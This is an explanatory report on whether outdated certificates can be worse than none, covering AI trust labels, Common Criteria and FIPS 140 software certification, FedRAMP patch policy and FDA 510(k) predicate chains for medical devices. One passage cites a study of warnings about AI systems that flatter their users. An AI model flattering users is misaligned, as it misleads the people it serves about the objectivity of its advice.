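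Hundreds of companies kept renewing their TRUSTe seals, which is indirect evidence that some visitors did not discount them. If everyone had known how little the seal meant, sites would have had less reason to pay up to $7,999 a year for it. Sites could also measure the seal's value by showing it to only some visitors. Edelman suggests that some visitors were slow to learn or naive. But companies may have had other reasons to renew, since TRUSTe also helped them certify under an agreement on sending personal data from Europe to the United States.

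### Labels and trust in AI

Experiments with labels for AI systems measure users' responses more directly. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk et al., 2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as route planning, and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. They then read about a certification label and rated the same systems again as if they had earned it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones.

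The study had no control group, so some of this increase may have come from asking people the same question twice. People who have just read about a label can also guess which way the researchers expect their answers to move.

Studies that showed different labels to different people have mostly found weaker effects. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could give any part of it to a financial adviser to invest. The adviser was either a certified human or an AI system. The AI system came with no assurance, a certificate from TÜV (a well-known German testing organisation), or a mathematical proof that it worked correctly.

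| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI with a certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI with a mathematical proof | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The differences between the three AI advisers were small enough to be due to chance. People felt they understood the AI with the proof better than the one with no assurance, but they did not trust it more. Learning how the investment had turned out affected their trust much more than the label did.

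This null result has limits. The money was imaginary, and the accompanying text warned that the certificate did not ensure that the system worked correctly, a warning many real labels lack. The sample was also small enough that a true difference of a few thousand euros could have gone unnoticed.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally made no difference to trust, except among people who trusted the organisation that issued them. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent, but it did not significantly change people's judgements about specific situations.

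People's stated views on certificates may not predict how they act on them. Tausch and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser. In their own experiment, the certificate had no clear effect on how much money people handed over.

If people respond this little, old certificates do less harm than in the worked example. Suppose only one user in ten skips the check because of the 12-month-old certificate. The average loss then rises from 10 to just 11.3. But the saving from a fresh certificate shrinks in the same proportion, from 8 per user to 0.8.

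None of these results shows how many people stop doing their own checks, because the studies mainly measured opinions. The amount people invested is the closest measure of how careful they were, but nobody could pay to test the adviser first.

A notice that a certificate is out of date might lower people's opinion of the certificate without changing what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different kind of message, warnings that an AI system tended to flatter its users. In an experiment with 2,610 people, these warnings lowered people's trust in the system and their view of its objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had only a limited effect on how much its advice influenced them.

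### How certificates lead to less care

People may take less care because they assume a certificate is still current, because they leave the checking to whoever issued it, or because relying on it protects them from blame.

People can mistakenly read an old certificate as current. Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, one of whom suggested that a label guarantees that work on the AI is continuing. The label in that study lasts three years, with two audits in that time, but the system can change between audits. People can also misread what a certificate covers. Tausch and colleagues describe research from 1999 in which a seal for a website's business and security practices raised shoppers' expectations of the products on sale.

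It is often sensible for buyers to rely on certificates, which save money because each buyer doesn't have to repeat the same tests. Spencer's *Characterising assurance* (2022) draws on 30 interviews with people who work in cyber security in the UK. At the time, the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security authority, was trying out detailed reports in place of pass-or-fail certificates. One interviewee, a senior evaluator at a testing laboratory, supported the change but said that everyone else really liked having a certificate "that they did not have to think about". The evaluator worried that a university with three IT staff would barely have time to read a 30-page report, let alone work out what it meant for them.

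Some buyers still test certified products themselves. A consultant who works with makers of high-security products told Spencer that before using a product on their networks, customers usually arranged their own penetration tests, in which a laboratory tries to break into it. These buyers have the money and expertise to check for themselves, so an old certificate is unlikely to do them much harm.

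A buyer who stops checking may also find it hard to start again. Suppose a user in the worked example lets their testing staff go while the certificate is fresh, so that a later check costs 25 instead of 10. Even if they discount the certificate correctly, a check is not worth paying for until the certificate is 13.4 months old. By then they expect to lose 25, while someone who never had a certificate and kept their staff still pays 10. Good's theorem does not apply here, because relying on the certificate has changed the user's options.

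A buyer who wants protection from blame may choose a certified product even while knowing that its certificate is old. The NCSC gave this kind of behaviour as one reason for closing most of its Commercial Product Assurance scheme, which had certified security products since 2012. It had found that buyers tended to choose older certified components "to tick a risk management box", when newer uncertified ones might be more secure. An NCSC technical lead gave Spencer the example of a router that gets a certificate and is replaced six months later by an improved version. A department that must use certified devices will buy the old one. The certificate does harm even if its claim is still true of the older router, and checking that router would not help.

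Most of Spencer's interviewees were also sceptical of formal certificates. One told him about a telecoms company that gave a laptop the same name as its network and obtained a security certificate for the laptop. It could then hang a certificate on the wall that appeared to cover the whole network. The company was apparently making a point, and the interviewee did not witness the event. Spencer studies how such stories shape the field and does not measure how common each view is, so the interviews cannot show how many buyers act on their doubts.

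### Who pays and who bears the failure

Anderson and Fuloria explain much of this by looking at who pays for certification and who suffers when a product fails. They start from an economic model of used cars in which only sellers know which cars are bad. Suppose half the cars in a town are worth $2,000 and half $1,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most about $1,500, so owners of good cars refuse to sell, and soon almost every car on the market is bad. Certificates can fix this by letting buyers identify the good products.

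The maker of a product often chooses and pays the laboratory that tests it, and someone else may bear most of the loss if the product fails. Anderson and Fuloria state the general principle that if Alice guards a system and Bob pays when it fails, Alice will not work hard enough to protect it.

Anderson and Fuloria's main example is the chip-and-PIN bank card. Banks in some countries used claims about the system's security to argue that a customer whose PIN had been used must have been careless or dishonest. This moved some of the cost of fraud from the banks to customers and shops, so the banks had less reason to prevent it. Card fraud in the UK rose by half in the three years after the system's introduction. They attribute the rise to this shift in liability, but the figure alone does not rule out other causes, such as growth in card payments.

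Websites paid for TRUSTe's seals, too, while visitors bore the consequences if a site misused their data. Edelman points out that TRUSTe even told users in its terms and conditions not to rely on its certifications.

The worked example can show how much blame matters. Suppose a manager pays the 10 for a check out of their own budget. They bear the full loss of 100 if an uncertified product fails, but only 20 if a certified one fails, because they can point to the certificate. Other people bear the remaining 80. For this manager, checking a certified product is not worth the cost until the chance of a flaw reaches 50%, which takes about 34 months. If everyone's losses are counted, the check is worth its cost after 4.3 months. Printing the certificate's date in larger type would not help, because the manager already knows it.

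Anderson and Fuloria therefore recommend that the people who bear the losses should drive certification. They think this is realistic for industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations and factories, because plant owners are powerful customers who lose a great deal if an attack succeeds. Shell, for example, had agreed to push for a particular security certificate in its supplier requirements. (ABB, which makes industrial control equipment, funded Fuloria's research.) Such an owner has good reason to ask how old a certificate is. The recommendation is harder to apply to website visitors, who each have little at stake and cannot easily act together.

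### Testing the effect of age

The label studies compared a label with no label, or one kind of label with another, but did not compare new labels with old ones, so they cannot show how much less people trust a label as it ages. The TRUSTe case involves overdue reviews but includes no data on visitors' behavior, and the NCSC's account of buyers choosing older products gives no numbers.

A suitable experiment would give people real money and ask them to choose between using a product and paying for a check first. Some would see a product with no certificate, and others would see one with a certificate dated today or 6, 12 or 24 months ago. Everyone would get the same information about how quickly flaws arise. With the figures from the worked example, an ideal buyer would skip the check only when the certificate was new. The old certificate would have done harm if people who saw a 12-month-old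 one checked less often and ended up with less money than people who saw none.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to study a different question. They built a simulated market for AI products, varied the number of poor products and the amount of information disclosed, and compared people's choices with those of an ideal buyer who follows Bayes' rule. Adding the age of a certificate to such a market would be a fairly small change.

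The same experiment could also separate the reasons people take less care. The researchers could make the date more prominent for some participants to see how many had overlooked it. They could let others pass most of their losses to another player whenever the product had a certificate, to measure the effect of protection from blame. They could also run several rounds and let the certificates age between them, to test whether people start checking again after relying on certificates for a while.

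About 350 people in each group would give the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in checking from 70% to 60%. Online volunteers playing for small sums may not behave like a hospital's purchasing department, so some participants should be people who buy certified products for a living.

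## Software security: flaws found after certification and pressure not to patch

Software is a good place to look for harm from outdated certificates because certification bodies publish the date they certified a product, and public databases record when flaws in it were disclosed. Software also changes much more often than body armour, and a supplier can sometimes fix a flaw within days. An old certificate can do harm if users keep trusting a product after researchers have found a flaw in it, or if a rule stops users from installing the fix.

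### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

A Common Criteria evaluation starts from the Security Target, a document in which the vendor specifies the part of the product to be evaluated and the security requirements it should meet. Vendors often base it on a standard template for their type of product, such as smartcards. An accredited laboratory tests the product against the Security Target, and a national authority reviews the work before issuing a certificate. The process can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

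Patel (2026), in *SoK*, draws on experience as an evaluator at an accredited US laboratory to explain how little a certificate covers. It applies to one version of a product in one configuration, because the test results depend on both. For example, an evaluator connects to a device repeatedly, offering one encryption method at a time, to see which ones it accepts. The device might accept a different set after a software update or after an administrator changes a setting.

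The vendor can also leave parts of the product out of the evaluation. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could not connect anything to the camera's local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the network interface.

The search for flaws is limited even inside the boundary. In evaluations based on a standard template, the evaluator looks through public sources for known flaws that might affect the product, then tries to exploit them, assuming an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. The search does not cover flaws published afterward. The evaluator may also miss an outdated library inside the product if the vendor has not listed it, because the evaluator searches for components by name.

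A buyer can find most of these limits in the published documents, but it takes work. *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026) is an interview with Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at Masaryk University in Czechia. She estimates that a purchasing manager who did not know the scheme could need more than an hour to find the certified version, configuration and exclusions. The documents also don't show what researchers have found since certification, or whether the certificate is still active.

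### How many flaws come to light later

Janovsky and other colleagues of Bakhtina at Masaryk University measured how often flaws come to light after certification. They compared the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates with the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of publicly known software flaws.

Matching products between the two sources was difficult because the database identifies each affected product by vendor, name and version in a standard format, while certificates have free-form titles. The researchers wrote a program that considered a match only if the vendors and main version numbers agreed. It then scored how similar the two names were, based on how many characters must be added or deleted to turn one into the other.

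To test the program, two of the researchers checked its matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% were correct. This check measured false matches but not missed ones. The program found a database entry for only 684 certificates, or 13%, and many real flaws never enter the database. The study therefore probably undercounts the flaws in certified products.

The program linked at least one known vulnerability to 88 of the active certificates and 274 of the archived ones. About 59% of the matched vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified, and in about 40% of cases the certificate was still in force at the time. These figures exclude smartcards, whose makers rarely report flaws to the database. The program found only two distinct vulnerabilities across all certified smartcards.

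The other 41% of vulnerabilities were already public when the product received its certificate. The laboratories did not necessarily miss them all. The certified version may have included a fix, which the public documents often do not mention, or the flaw may have been in a part of the product that the evaluation left out.

The study did not include uncertified products for comparison, so none of this shows that certified products are worse than others. The 59% figure also depends on how long products stay on the market. If a product is on sale for one year before certification and five years afterwards, and researchers disclose flaws in it at a steady rate, 83% of those flaws will become public after certification, however good or bad the product is. Researchers may also look harder for flaws in products that governments and banks use, and those products are more likely to have certificates.

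The study does show that a claim of "no known flaws" goes out of date. Many of these flaws were probably in the product when it was certified, so the product itself had not become worse. But once a flaw is public, attackers can use it, and the user's risk rises much as it does in the worked example.

An old certificate may still contain some useful information. Janovsky and colleagues tested whether products that had passed stricter evaluations had fewer or less severe flaws. A product's overall assurance level had almost no correlation with the number of flaws (−0.02) but a moderate negative correlation with their average severity (−0.28). Stricter testing may have caught the worst flaws, or vendors may seek high levels for particular kinds of product whose flaws tend to be less severe anyway.

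Users cannot count on the issuer to end a certificate when a flaw appears. Researchers found 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year, probably because someone ended them early. Only two of the 43 had a known vulnerability, so most seem to have ended early for other reasons.

Vendors can also make small changes to a certified product through a "maintenance update", without a full new evaluation. The researchers read 25 of these updates, all for products with a vulnerability that had become public after certification. One update, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was first certified. Another left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions to keep it switched off. According to several updates, a flaw was outside the scope of the evaluation, but the reasons were only in a confidential report. A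 careful user could not work out how much less to trust these certificates, because the necessary information was not public.

### ROCA: a flaw in certified chips

In 2017 researchers disclosed a flaw called ROCA in security chips made by the German company Infineon. The chips created RSA keys, which people use to sign documents and prove their identity. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers. It is normally safe to publish because nobody can recover the primes from their product in a reasonable time. Infineon's software library chose primes that followed a pattern, which made them much easier to recover. An attacker who had only the public key could work out the private key and sign documents as its owner.

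Many of the chips were certified at high assurance levels. Patel notes that these evaluations were meant to show that a chip could resist even highly capable attackers, so the laboratories did more than a shallow search.

The researchers first reported the flaw privately to Infineon, and the plan was to warn large users before the public found out. On 20 June 2017, an incident report from an affected Austrian organisation went to every EU member state. It listed two smartcard products and named the company that had assembled them, but not the chip's maker.

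The flaw also affected Estonia's national identity cards, which were not in the report. The cards used a different certified chip that contained the same library. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before municipal elections in which people could use the cards to vote online.

Janovsky and colleagues later tested whether someone could have found the Estonian card by following references between certificates. They started with the two products in the Austrian report, whose certificates led to those of two Infineon chips. More than 100 other certificates referred to those chips, but the Estonian card's was not among them. An automatic search was not enough to find it, because an expert would have had to realise that the problem was in the library and then search for every chip that contained that library.

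The public database was not much help either, because its entry for ROCA at first mentioned only a type of chip used in laptops and left out most of the affected smartcards. The entry did give the exact version of the library, but a search for that version number on the official Common Criteria website returned 32 certificates. The researchers' program linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that referred to them. The products covered by those 119 were not necessarily all vulnerable, since one certificate can refer to another for reasons unrelated to the flaw.

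Before the flaw was discovered, the Estonian certificate probably did little harm compared with having none. Few buyers could have found such a flaw themselves, and an uncertified card might have been worse. After the discovery, anyone could easily recognise an affected chip by testing its public key, so the certificate became dangerous to anyone who took it as a reason not to check. However, Estonia lost over two months to poor communication, and there is no evidence that officials delayed because they trusted the certificate.

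### How users leave the certified configuration

Even when nobody finds a flaw, users can end up with a product that differs from the one the laboratory tested. Patel lists this drift among nine ways Common Criteria evaluations fail.

Some users never reach the certified configuration. Vendors often put the instructions for it in a separate supplement, which administrators may not know exists. The instructions can also have steps missing or out of order, or use menu names that have changed since the vendor wrote them. Patel describes evaluators who had the test plan in front of them but got so lost that they had to reset the device and start again. Sometimes a device reaches the right settings but loses them when it restarts.

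Other users set the product up correctly but gradually move away from the certified settings. An administrator may turn on an outdated encryption method so that one old computer can connect, or change a setting to investigate a fault and forget to change it back. Each change is small and may be sensible. The device gives no warning that the certificate no longer applies, and in most organisations nobody is responsible for checking.

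Patel proposes that certified devices have a command that reports whether they are still in the evaluated configuration. Some vendors already supply tools that do this, and cryptographic modules have had indicators for their approved mode for years. Such a command would make it very easy for users to check their own devices, but it would cover only the settings and could not report an undiscovered flaw.

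The taxonomy does not show how common these failures are, and Patel makes no claims about this. Patel worked at one laboratory under one national scheme, mainly between 2019 and 2021, and relies on published sources for what happens after certification, since evaluators do not normally see that stage.

Security patches cause a more serious conflict, because users must either install the patch and leave the certified version or keep the certified version with a known flaw. The Common Criteria process for extending a certificate to a small update may take much longer than attackers need to start exploiting the flaw. Many users are free to install the patch anyway, but the choice is harder for those whose rules require a certified version.

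### A validated module with a known flaw

US federal agencies must protect sensitive data with encryption modules validated under FIPS 140. If a developer changes a module's code to repair a flaw, the repaired version is not validated until it goes through the same process. Other federal rules require agencies to install security updates, so an agency may be unable to obey both sets of rules at the same time.

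In May 2023, OpenSSL (2023) announced that its existing certificate now covered version 3.0.8 of its module, which fixed two known flaws inside the validated part. Until then, users who insisted on a validated version had to use one with those flaws. OpenSSL did not state in the announcement how serious the flaws were or whether anyone had exploited them. It now keeps a public page, *CVEs and the FIPS provider*, where users can look up which known flaws affect its validated modules.

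The wait for a new validation can be long. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a page from the Masaryk University project, tracks an Intel module that spent at least 341 days in the government's queue. Its review had not begun for the first 250 days. After the review began, the laboratory spent another 40 days dealing with comments. This one module may not be typical, and small changes to an existing module can go through faster. SafeLogic's *FedRAMP 20x Makes Cryptography Compliance Process Easier* warns that a repair could lead to another two years of certification work. SafeLogic sells validated modules, so it has a commercial interest in how customers see the process.

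The cost of waiting is easy to estimate in a simple model. Suppose that attackers have a 1% chance each month of exploiting the known flaw, and that a successful attack costs the user 100. If the user keeps the validated version for *m* months, the expected loss is

100 × (1 − 0.99^m)

Suppose also that the repaired version has a 2% chance of containing a new flaw that validation would have caught, which would also cause a loss of 100. A user who installs it immediately has an expected loss of 2. (Both versions may have other unknown flaws, but these affect the two options equally.) Waiting more than about two months is worse than installing immediately. The expected loss is 10.5 for a wait of 11 months, about as long as the Intel module's, and 17.4 for a wait of 19 months.

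As with any compulsory assurance, knowing that the validation is out of date does not help the user. This is the clearest way an old certificate can be worse than none, because without the certificate and the rule that depends on it, the user would have installed the patch.

The harm comes from the rule and doesn't show that validation is useless. Testing finds mistakes in encryption software that most buyers could not find themselves. Without a validation requirement, some agencies might have bought a much worse module. The rule does harm only between a patch's release and its validation, and only if the flaw is more dangerous than an untested patch.

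### FedRAMP puts the repair first

Under a policy adopted in January 2025, FedRAMP, the US programme for cloud services, "generally prefers" an unvalidated module with no known flaws to a validated module with known flaws (FedRAMP, 2025). This goes against NIST's position that data protected by an unvalidated module counts as unprotected.

The policy describes two ways of receiving software. A provider on the "update stream" installs the latest version whether or not it is validated, while a provider on the "validated module stream" installs only validated versions, even when newer ones exist. According to SafeLogic, cloud providers historically used the validated module stream. Providers now have to state which stream they use by default and base that choice on a risk assessment. FedRAMP encourages the update stream.

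When someone discovers a flaw, the provider must check whether a newer version fixes it. If one does, the provider must update promptly where feasible, even if the new version has not been validated. If there is no suitable update, the provider must record a plan for dealing with the flaw, so that agencies can see the risk.

FedRAMP gives two main reasons for preferring repairs. First, many updates do not change the encryption functions that the laboratory tested, so little of the original evidence is lost. In the simple model, the chance that the repair contains a new flaw would then be well below 2%. Second, keeping an old module can force a provider to keep old versions of other software that depends on it, so a rule meant to protect encryption can leave more serious flaws elsewhere in the system.

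A validated module with a known flaw may still be safer than an untested repair if the provider has already blocked attacks on the flaw by other means. In the simple model, if blocking cut the chance of an attack from 1% to 0.1% a month, the expected loss from waiting 11 months would be 1.1, compared with 2 for the untested repair. Providers should also consider how mature the software is, how closely the update follows the validated code, and whether the supplier has a good record of getting its modules validated.

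The policy still requires providers to pursue validation. Those on the update stream of a validated module must keep evidence that each updated major version was submitted to the validation programme within six months of release. FedRAMP also wants suppliers to run NIST's tests of the individual encryption algorithms. These tests can run automatically for each release, so even an unvalidated update can come with some new evidence. They do not fully replace validation, because an algorithm can work correctly inside a module that handles its keys badly.

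FedRAMP kept this approach in its newer rules. Its *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) accepts either a validated module or an update stream of a module with an active validation. Even providers with Class D certifications, who must use one or the other, can choose the update stream. The rules apply to existing certifications from January 2027, with a grace period.

The 2025 policy is good evidence that the conflict is real, since a government programme had to set aside its usual preference for validated software to deal with it. It is weaker evidence of how much harm the conflict caused, because FedRAMP gives no figures for attacks on validated modules whose flaws already had a fix. The policy also covers only cloud services in the programme, so an agency that runs encryption software on its own servers gets no exception.

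### Old modules on the historical list

A module can also lose its active status without being patched, as the FIPS 140-2 modules did when they moved to the historical list on 21 September 2026. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* describes the new standard as having few major technical changes. Most of the differences concern procedures and the international documents it is based on. The move is therefore weak evidence that any particular module had become unsafe. NIST even supports buying more FIPS 140-2 modules for existing systems, and it warned that the selection of FIPS 140-3 modules might be limited for several years. On 4 December 2026, the active list contained 771 certificates.

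OpenSSL's modules show that this status has little to do with known flaws. The two certificates for versions 3.0.8 and 3.0.9 had an end date of 21 September 2026, while the one for version 3.1.2 runs until March 2030. These dates follow from the edition of the standard and the date of validation. Before the update of May 2023, OpenSSL's certificate was active even though the validated version had two known flaws. An agency that treated "active" as safe and "historical" as unsafe could easily make the wrong choice.

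The historical label gives agencies some useful information. NIST says the documents for these modules may not reflect its latest guidance, so a user who follows them could set up the module in a way that NIST no longer approves. But an agency's decision to keep such a module is only as good as its own check. A large agency with encryption specialists can look up the module's known flaws and test its settings, while a small one may keep using the module without doing either.

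### New encryption has to wait too

A rule that requires validated software can delay improvements as well as repairs. Hurst examined how many validated modules included new encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Of 854 records under FIPS 140-3, only 23 covered at least one of the two main methods, one for agreeing on secret keys and one for digital signatures. Seventeen of these were for software and six for specialised hardware. Eight of the software certificates covered the signature method, and six of those dated from November 2026.

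Meanwhile, browsers and the standard version of OpenSSL already used the new method for agreeing on keys, so customers who did not need validated modules could get it earlier than those who did. The delay matters most for data that must stay secret for many years, since an attacker can record it today and decrypt it once a powerful enough quantum computer exists.

A new validation does not help every customer immediately. Many products have a built-in encryption library, so updating OpenSSL on a server may not change the copy that the product uses. The customer has to wait for the manufacturer to release a new version with the validated module. Adding an operating environment that the laboratory did not test requires a separate submission to the validation programme.

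FedRAMP's exception for updates does not solve this problem. In October 2026, FedRAMP added a note to its rules explaining that a new algorithm in an update does not count as part of the validated module's update stream, because nobody has validated it. This distinction is reasonable. Most of the old evidence still applies after a small repair to a tested module, but that evidence does not cover a completely new algorithm, which is also more likely to contain a serious mistake. However, users bound by the rule may stay with older encryption for longer.

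### Attestations about how a company works

Certificates for a single version are hard to keep up to date when the software changes every week. An alternative is to ask the producer about its working methods, which change less often. The US government tried this with its Secure Software Development Attestation Form, published in 2024 for companies that sold software to federal agencies. A company representative signed the form to confirm that the company followed practices such as protecting the computers on which it built software, tracking outside components and checking for vulnerabilities.

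Because the form was about practices, an ordinary update did not make it outdated. The company also had to promise to notify agencies if it stopped following any of the practices. Readers of a Common Criteria certificate get no comparable notice when the product no longer matches the tested version.

Even on the day a company signed it, the form gave little information about whether a particular version was safe, because a company can follow good practices and still release a version with a serious flaw. The duty to notify agencies also worked only if the company noticed that its practices had slipped and was willing to admit it.

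In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, ended the government-wide requirement with memorandum M-26-05, though agencies could still ask for the form. OMB argued that the process was burdensome, put compliance ahead of real investment in security, and had diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs. Its main objection was not that the attestations went out of date.

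OMB argues that an assurance takes effort away from other work, which can be a drawback even if every statement on the form is true and current. If agencies had been collecting signatures instead of examining their most important software, ending the requirement could make them safer. But an agency that drops the form without replacing it with a check of its own saves some paperwork and loses the supplier's promise to warn it when the supplier's practices change.

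## Medical devices: clearances that rest on older devices

A software certificate at least covers an earlier version of the same product, but much of the evidence behind a medical device clearance may concern a different product, sometimes one that surgeons stopped using decades ago. The newer product normally keeps its clearance even if the older one turns out to be unsafe.

### How the 510(k) route works

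US law has sorted medical devices into three classes by risk since 1976. Toothbrushes are in class I, infusion pumps in class II, and high-risk devices in class III. A class III device normally needs premarket approval, which requires clinical data. Most other devices either need no review or go through a less strict one called 510(k), named after a section of the law.

The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023), a draft guide for manufacturers, describes the clearance process. The manufacturer chooses a predicate, an older device to compare with the new one, and sends its submission to the FDA at least 90 days before it plans to start sales. The FDA first decides whether the two devices have the same intended use. It then compares their materials, design, energy source and other features. If these differ significantly, the FDA asks whether the differences raise new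 kinds of safety questions, and whether the manufacturer's data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

The data seldom include a clinical trial, and sometimes there are hardly any data. In December 2004 the FDA cleared a Biomet hip system. The summary in the file (FDA, 2004) lists "None provided" under both clinical and non-clinical testing.

A predicate can be a device that was on sale before the 1976 law or one that was cleared through 510(k). Device A can therefore be the predicate for device B, and B the predicate for C. The FDA compares C only with B. If nobody ever assessed A's safety, even correct findings at every step show only that C is about as safe as a device whose safety is unknown.

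Mistakes can also build up along the chain. Suppose each finding of equivalence has a 95% chance of being right and the mistakes are independent. After seven findings, the chance that all seven are right is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. New tests at each step would catch some of the mistakes.

The law rules out a predicate only if the FDA itself removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded. This rarely happens, because manufacturers nearly always recall faulty devices themselves. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), from the US government's audit office, the GAO, counts 3,934 device recalls in the fiscal years 2020 to 2024, all voluntary. A manufacturer may therefore use a predicate that has had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, for faults that could cause serious injury or death. (Class I devices, confusingly, are the least risky.) A recall can also be a repair or a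 correction, so a recalled device may still be on sale.

### From three abandoned hips to a recall

The best-documented chain of clearances leads to the ASR XL, an artificial hip from DePuy in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the hip's predicates, the older devices on which its clearance rested, back more than five decades and identifies 95 of them.

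The chain ended with three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Manufacturers had dropped all three long before 2008 because patients who had them were much more likely to need a second operation to replace the implant. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), the ASR XL also combined features that each had a precedent but had never been together in one device.

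Metal hips were in class III, so Congress had intended them to go through premarket approval. The law let some older types of class III device use 510(k) temporarily, and in 1990 Congress told the FDA to schedule the end of this arrangement. At the end of 2012, 19 types were still using it.

In September 2008, two months after the clearance, Australia's national joint replacement register reported that patients with the ASR XL needed repeat surgery at a high rate. DePuy withdrew the implant there in 2009, giving "declining demand" as one reason. In 2010 the register for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with the implant had needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy then recalled it worldwide.

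*Living with a recalled implant* reports that about 93,000 people worldwide received some type of ASR hip between July 2003 and August 2010. The FDA's July 2008 clearance explains only part of that total, because the count includes other countries and starts five years earlier. In UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), Redberg describes painful implants, metal ions in the blood with unknown effects, and patients who needed walkers or wheelchairs after repeated operations.

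Without the clearance, most American patients who got an ASR XL would presumably have had a different artificial hip. If about 3% of artificial hips on average need a repeat operation within five years, the ASR XL led to roughly ten extra operations per 100 patients. Differences between the patients may explain some of that gap, but it is too large to dismiss. The clearance probably left these patients worse off than no clearance would have.

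The clearance was new in 2008, so a surgeon who looked at its date would have had no reason to discount it. But it traced back to three hips whose legal status was outdated, because the law still accepted them as predicates after surgeons had stopped using them. Surgeons could, however, have checked the Australian register. Ardaugh and colleagues note that it showed the problem after nine months of follow-up, so anyone who consulted it from September 2008 could have chosen another implant.

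### Recent predicates with old ancestors

Clearances for surgical mesh, which surgeons use to strengthen weak tissue, often rest on long chains of older devices. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015 back to 400 earlier devices. A typical new mesh had 33 ancestors over seven generations, and one had 165.

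Of the 74 meshes with a known predicate, 52 traced back to products from before 1976, and the other 22 could be traced only as far as a device with no published predicate. Each submission still looked up to date, because the immediate predicates were on average only about 4.5 years older than the new meshes. Almost all the devices in the network came from six old products. One of them, Mersilene, had 183 descendants.

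Zargar and Carr also looked for public evidence on the 11 meshes that had more than 100 descendants each. They found no published clinical data for any of them. For three, they found mentions of laboratory tests but no details.

Manufacturers had recalled three of the 400 ancestors because flaws in their design or materials had caused serious, lasting injuries. These three had been on sale for three to five years before their recalls, long enough for other manufacturers to cite them. Twelve of the 74 newer meshes (16%) descended from at least one of them, usually about three generations back. Zargar and Carr did not test whether the 12 had the same flaws, so the recalls weakened the support for these meshes but did not show that they were harmful. A buyer would have had trouble discovering that a mesh descended from a recalled one, because each public summary lists only the immediate predicates.

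### Do recalled predicates lead to more recalls?

Two studies published in JAMA in January 2023 examined whether a device's recalls were statistically linked to its predicates. Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, started with the 156 devices with 510(k) clearance that had a Class I recall from 2017 to 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of these, and 56 of the 127 (44.1%) had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall.

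Of the 156 recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for a total of 265 newer devices. Fifty of the 104 (48.1%) were predicates for at least one newer device that later had a Class I recall.

These percentages do not measure risk, because the study began with devices that had already failed. To measure risk, Kadakia and colleagues compared devices whose predicates had Class I recalls with devices from a matched group of predicates. The first group was 6.4 times as likely to have a later Class I recall (95% confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4).

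The link could arise because new devices copy flaws from their predicates. It could also arise because some kinds of device have more serious recalls than others, regardless of predicate, and a device's predicate is usually of the same kind, as when one ventilator cites another. Matching can remove only part of this difference between kinds. A manufacturer may also have a good reason to cite a recalled device. If it has corrected a fault in its own pump, the old pump is the natural predicate for the new one, and forbidding this could lead the manufacturer to cite a less similar device.

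Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees* reports that only about a quarter of the recalled predicates were recalled before the FDA cleared the next device. In the other cases, a ban on recalled predicates would have come too late, because the new device was already on sale when its predicate was recalled. The FDA would have had to go back and review the new device. Recalls also take time to begin. Healio (2024) describes a study of 157 heart and blood-vessel devices with Class I recalls, in which the number of reported safety events before a recall ranged from six to 54.

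Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, used a much larger sample of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018. They used a program to extract the predicates from the public documents, then estimated how the chance of a Class I or Class II recall by the end of 2020 varied with the predicates' number, age and recall status. In the sample, 4,007 devices (11.4%) were recalled.

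Devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls had a recall probability 9.3 percentage points higher than devices whose predicates had none, an increase of 81.2% relative to the average. The estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 2.8 to 15.8 points) because only 0.8% of the sample, about 280 devices, cited such predicates. Nearly 94% of devices had no ongoing recalls among their predicates, so even a ban on citing any predicate with an ongoing recall would have affected few submissions.

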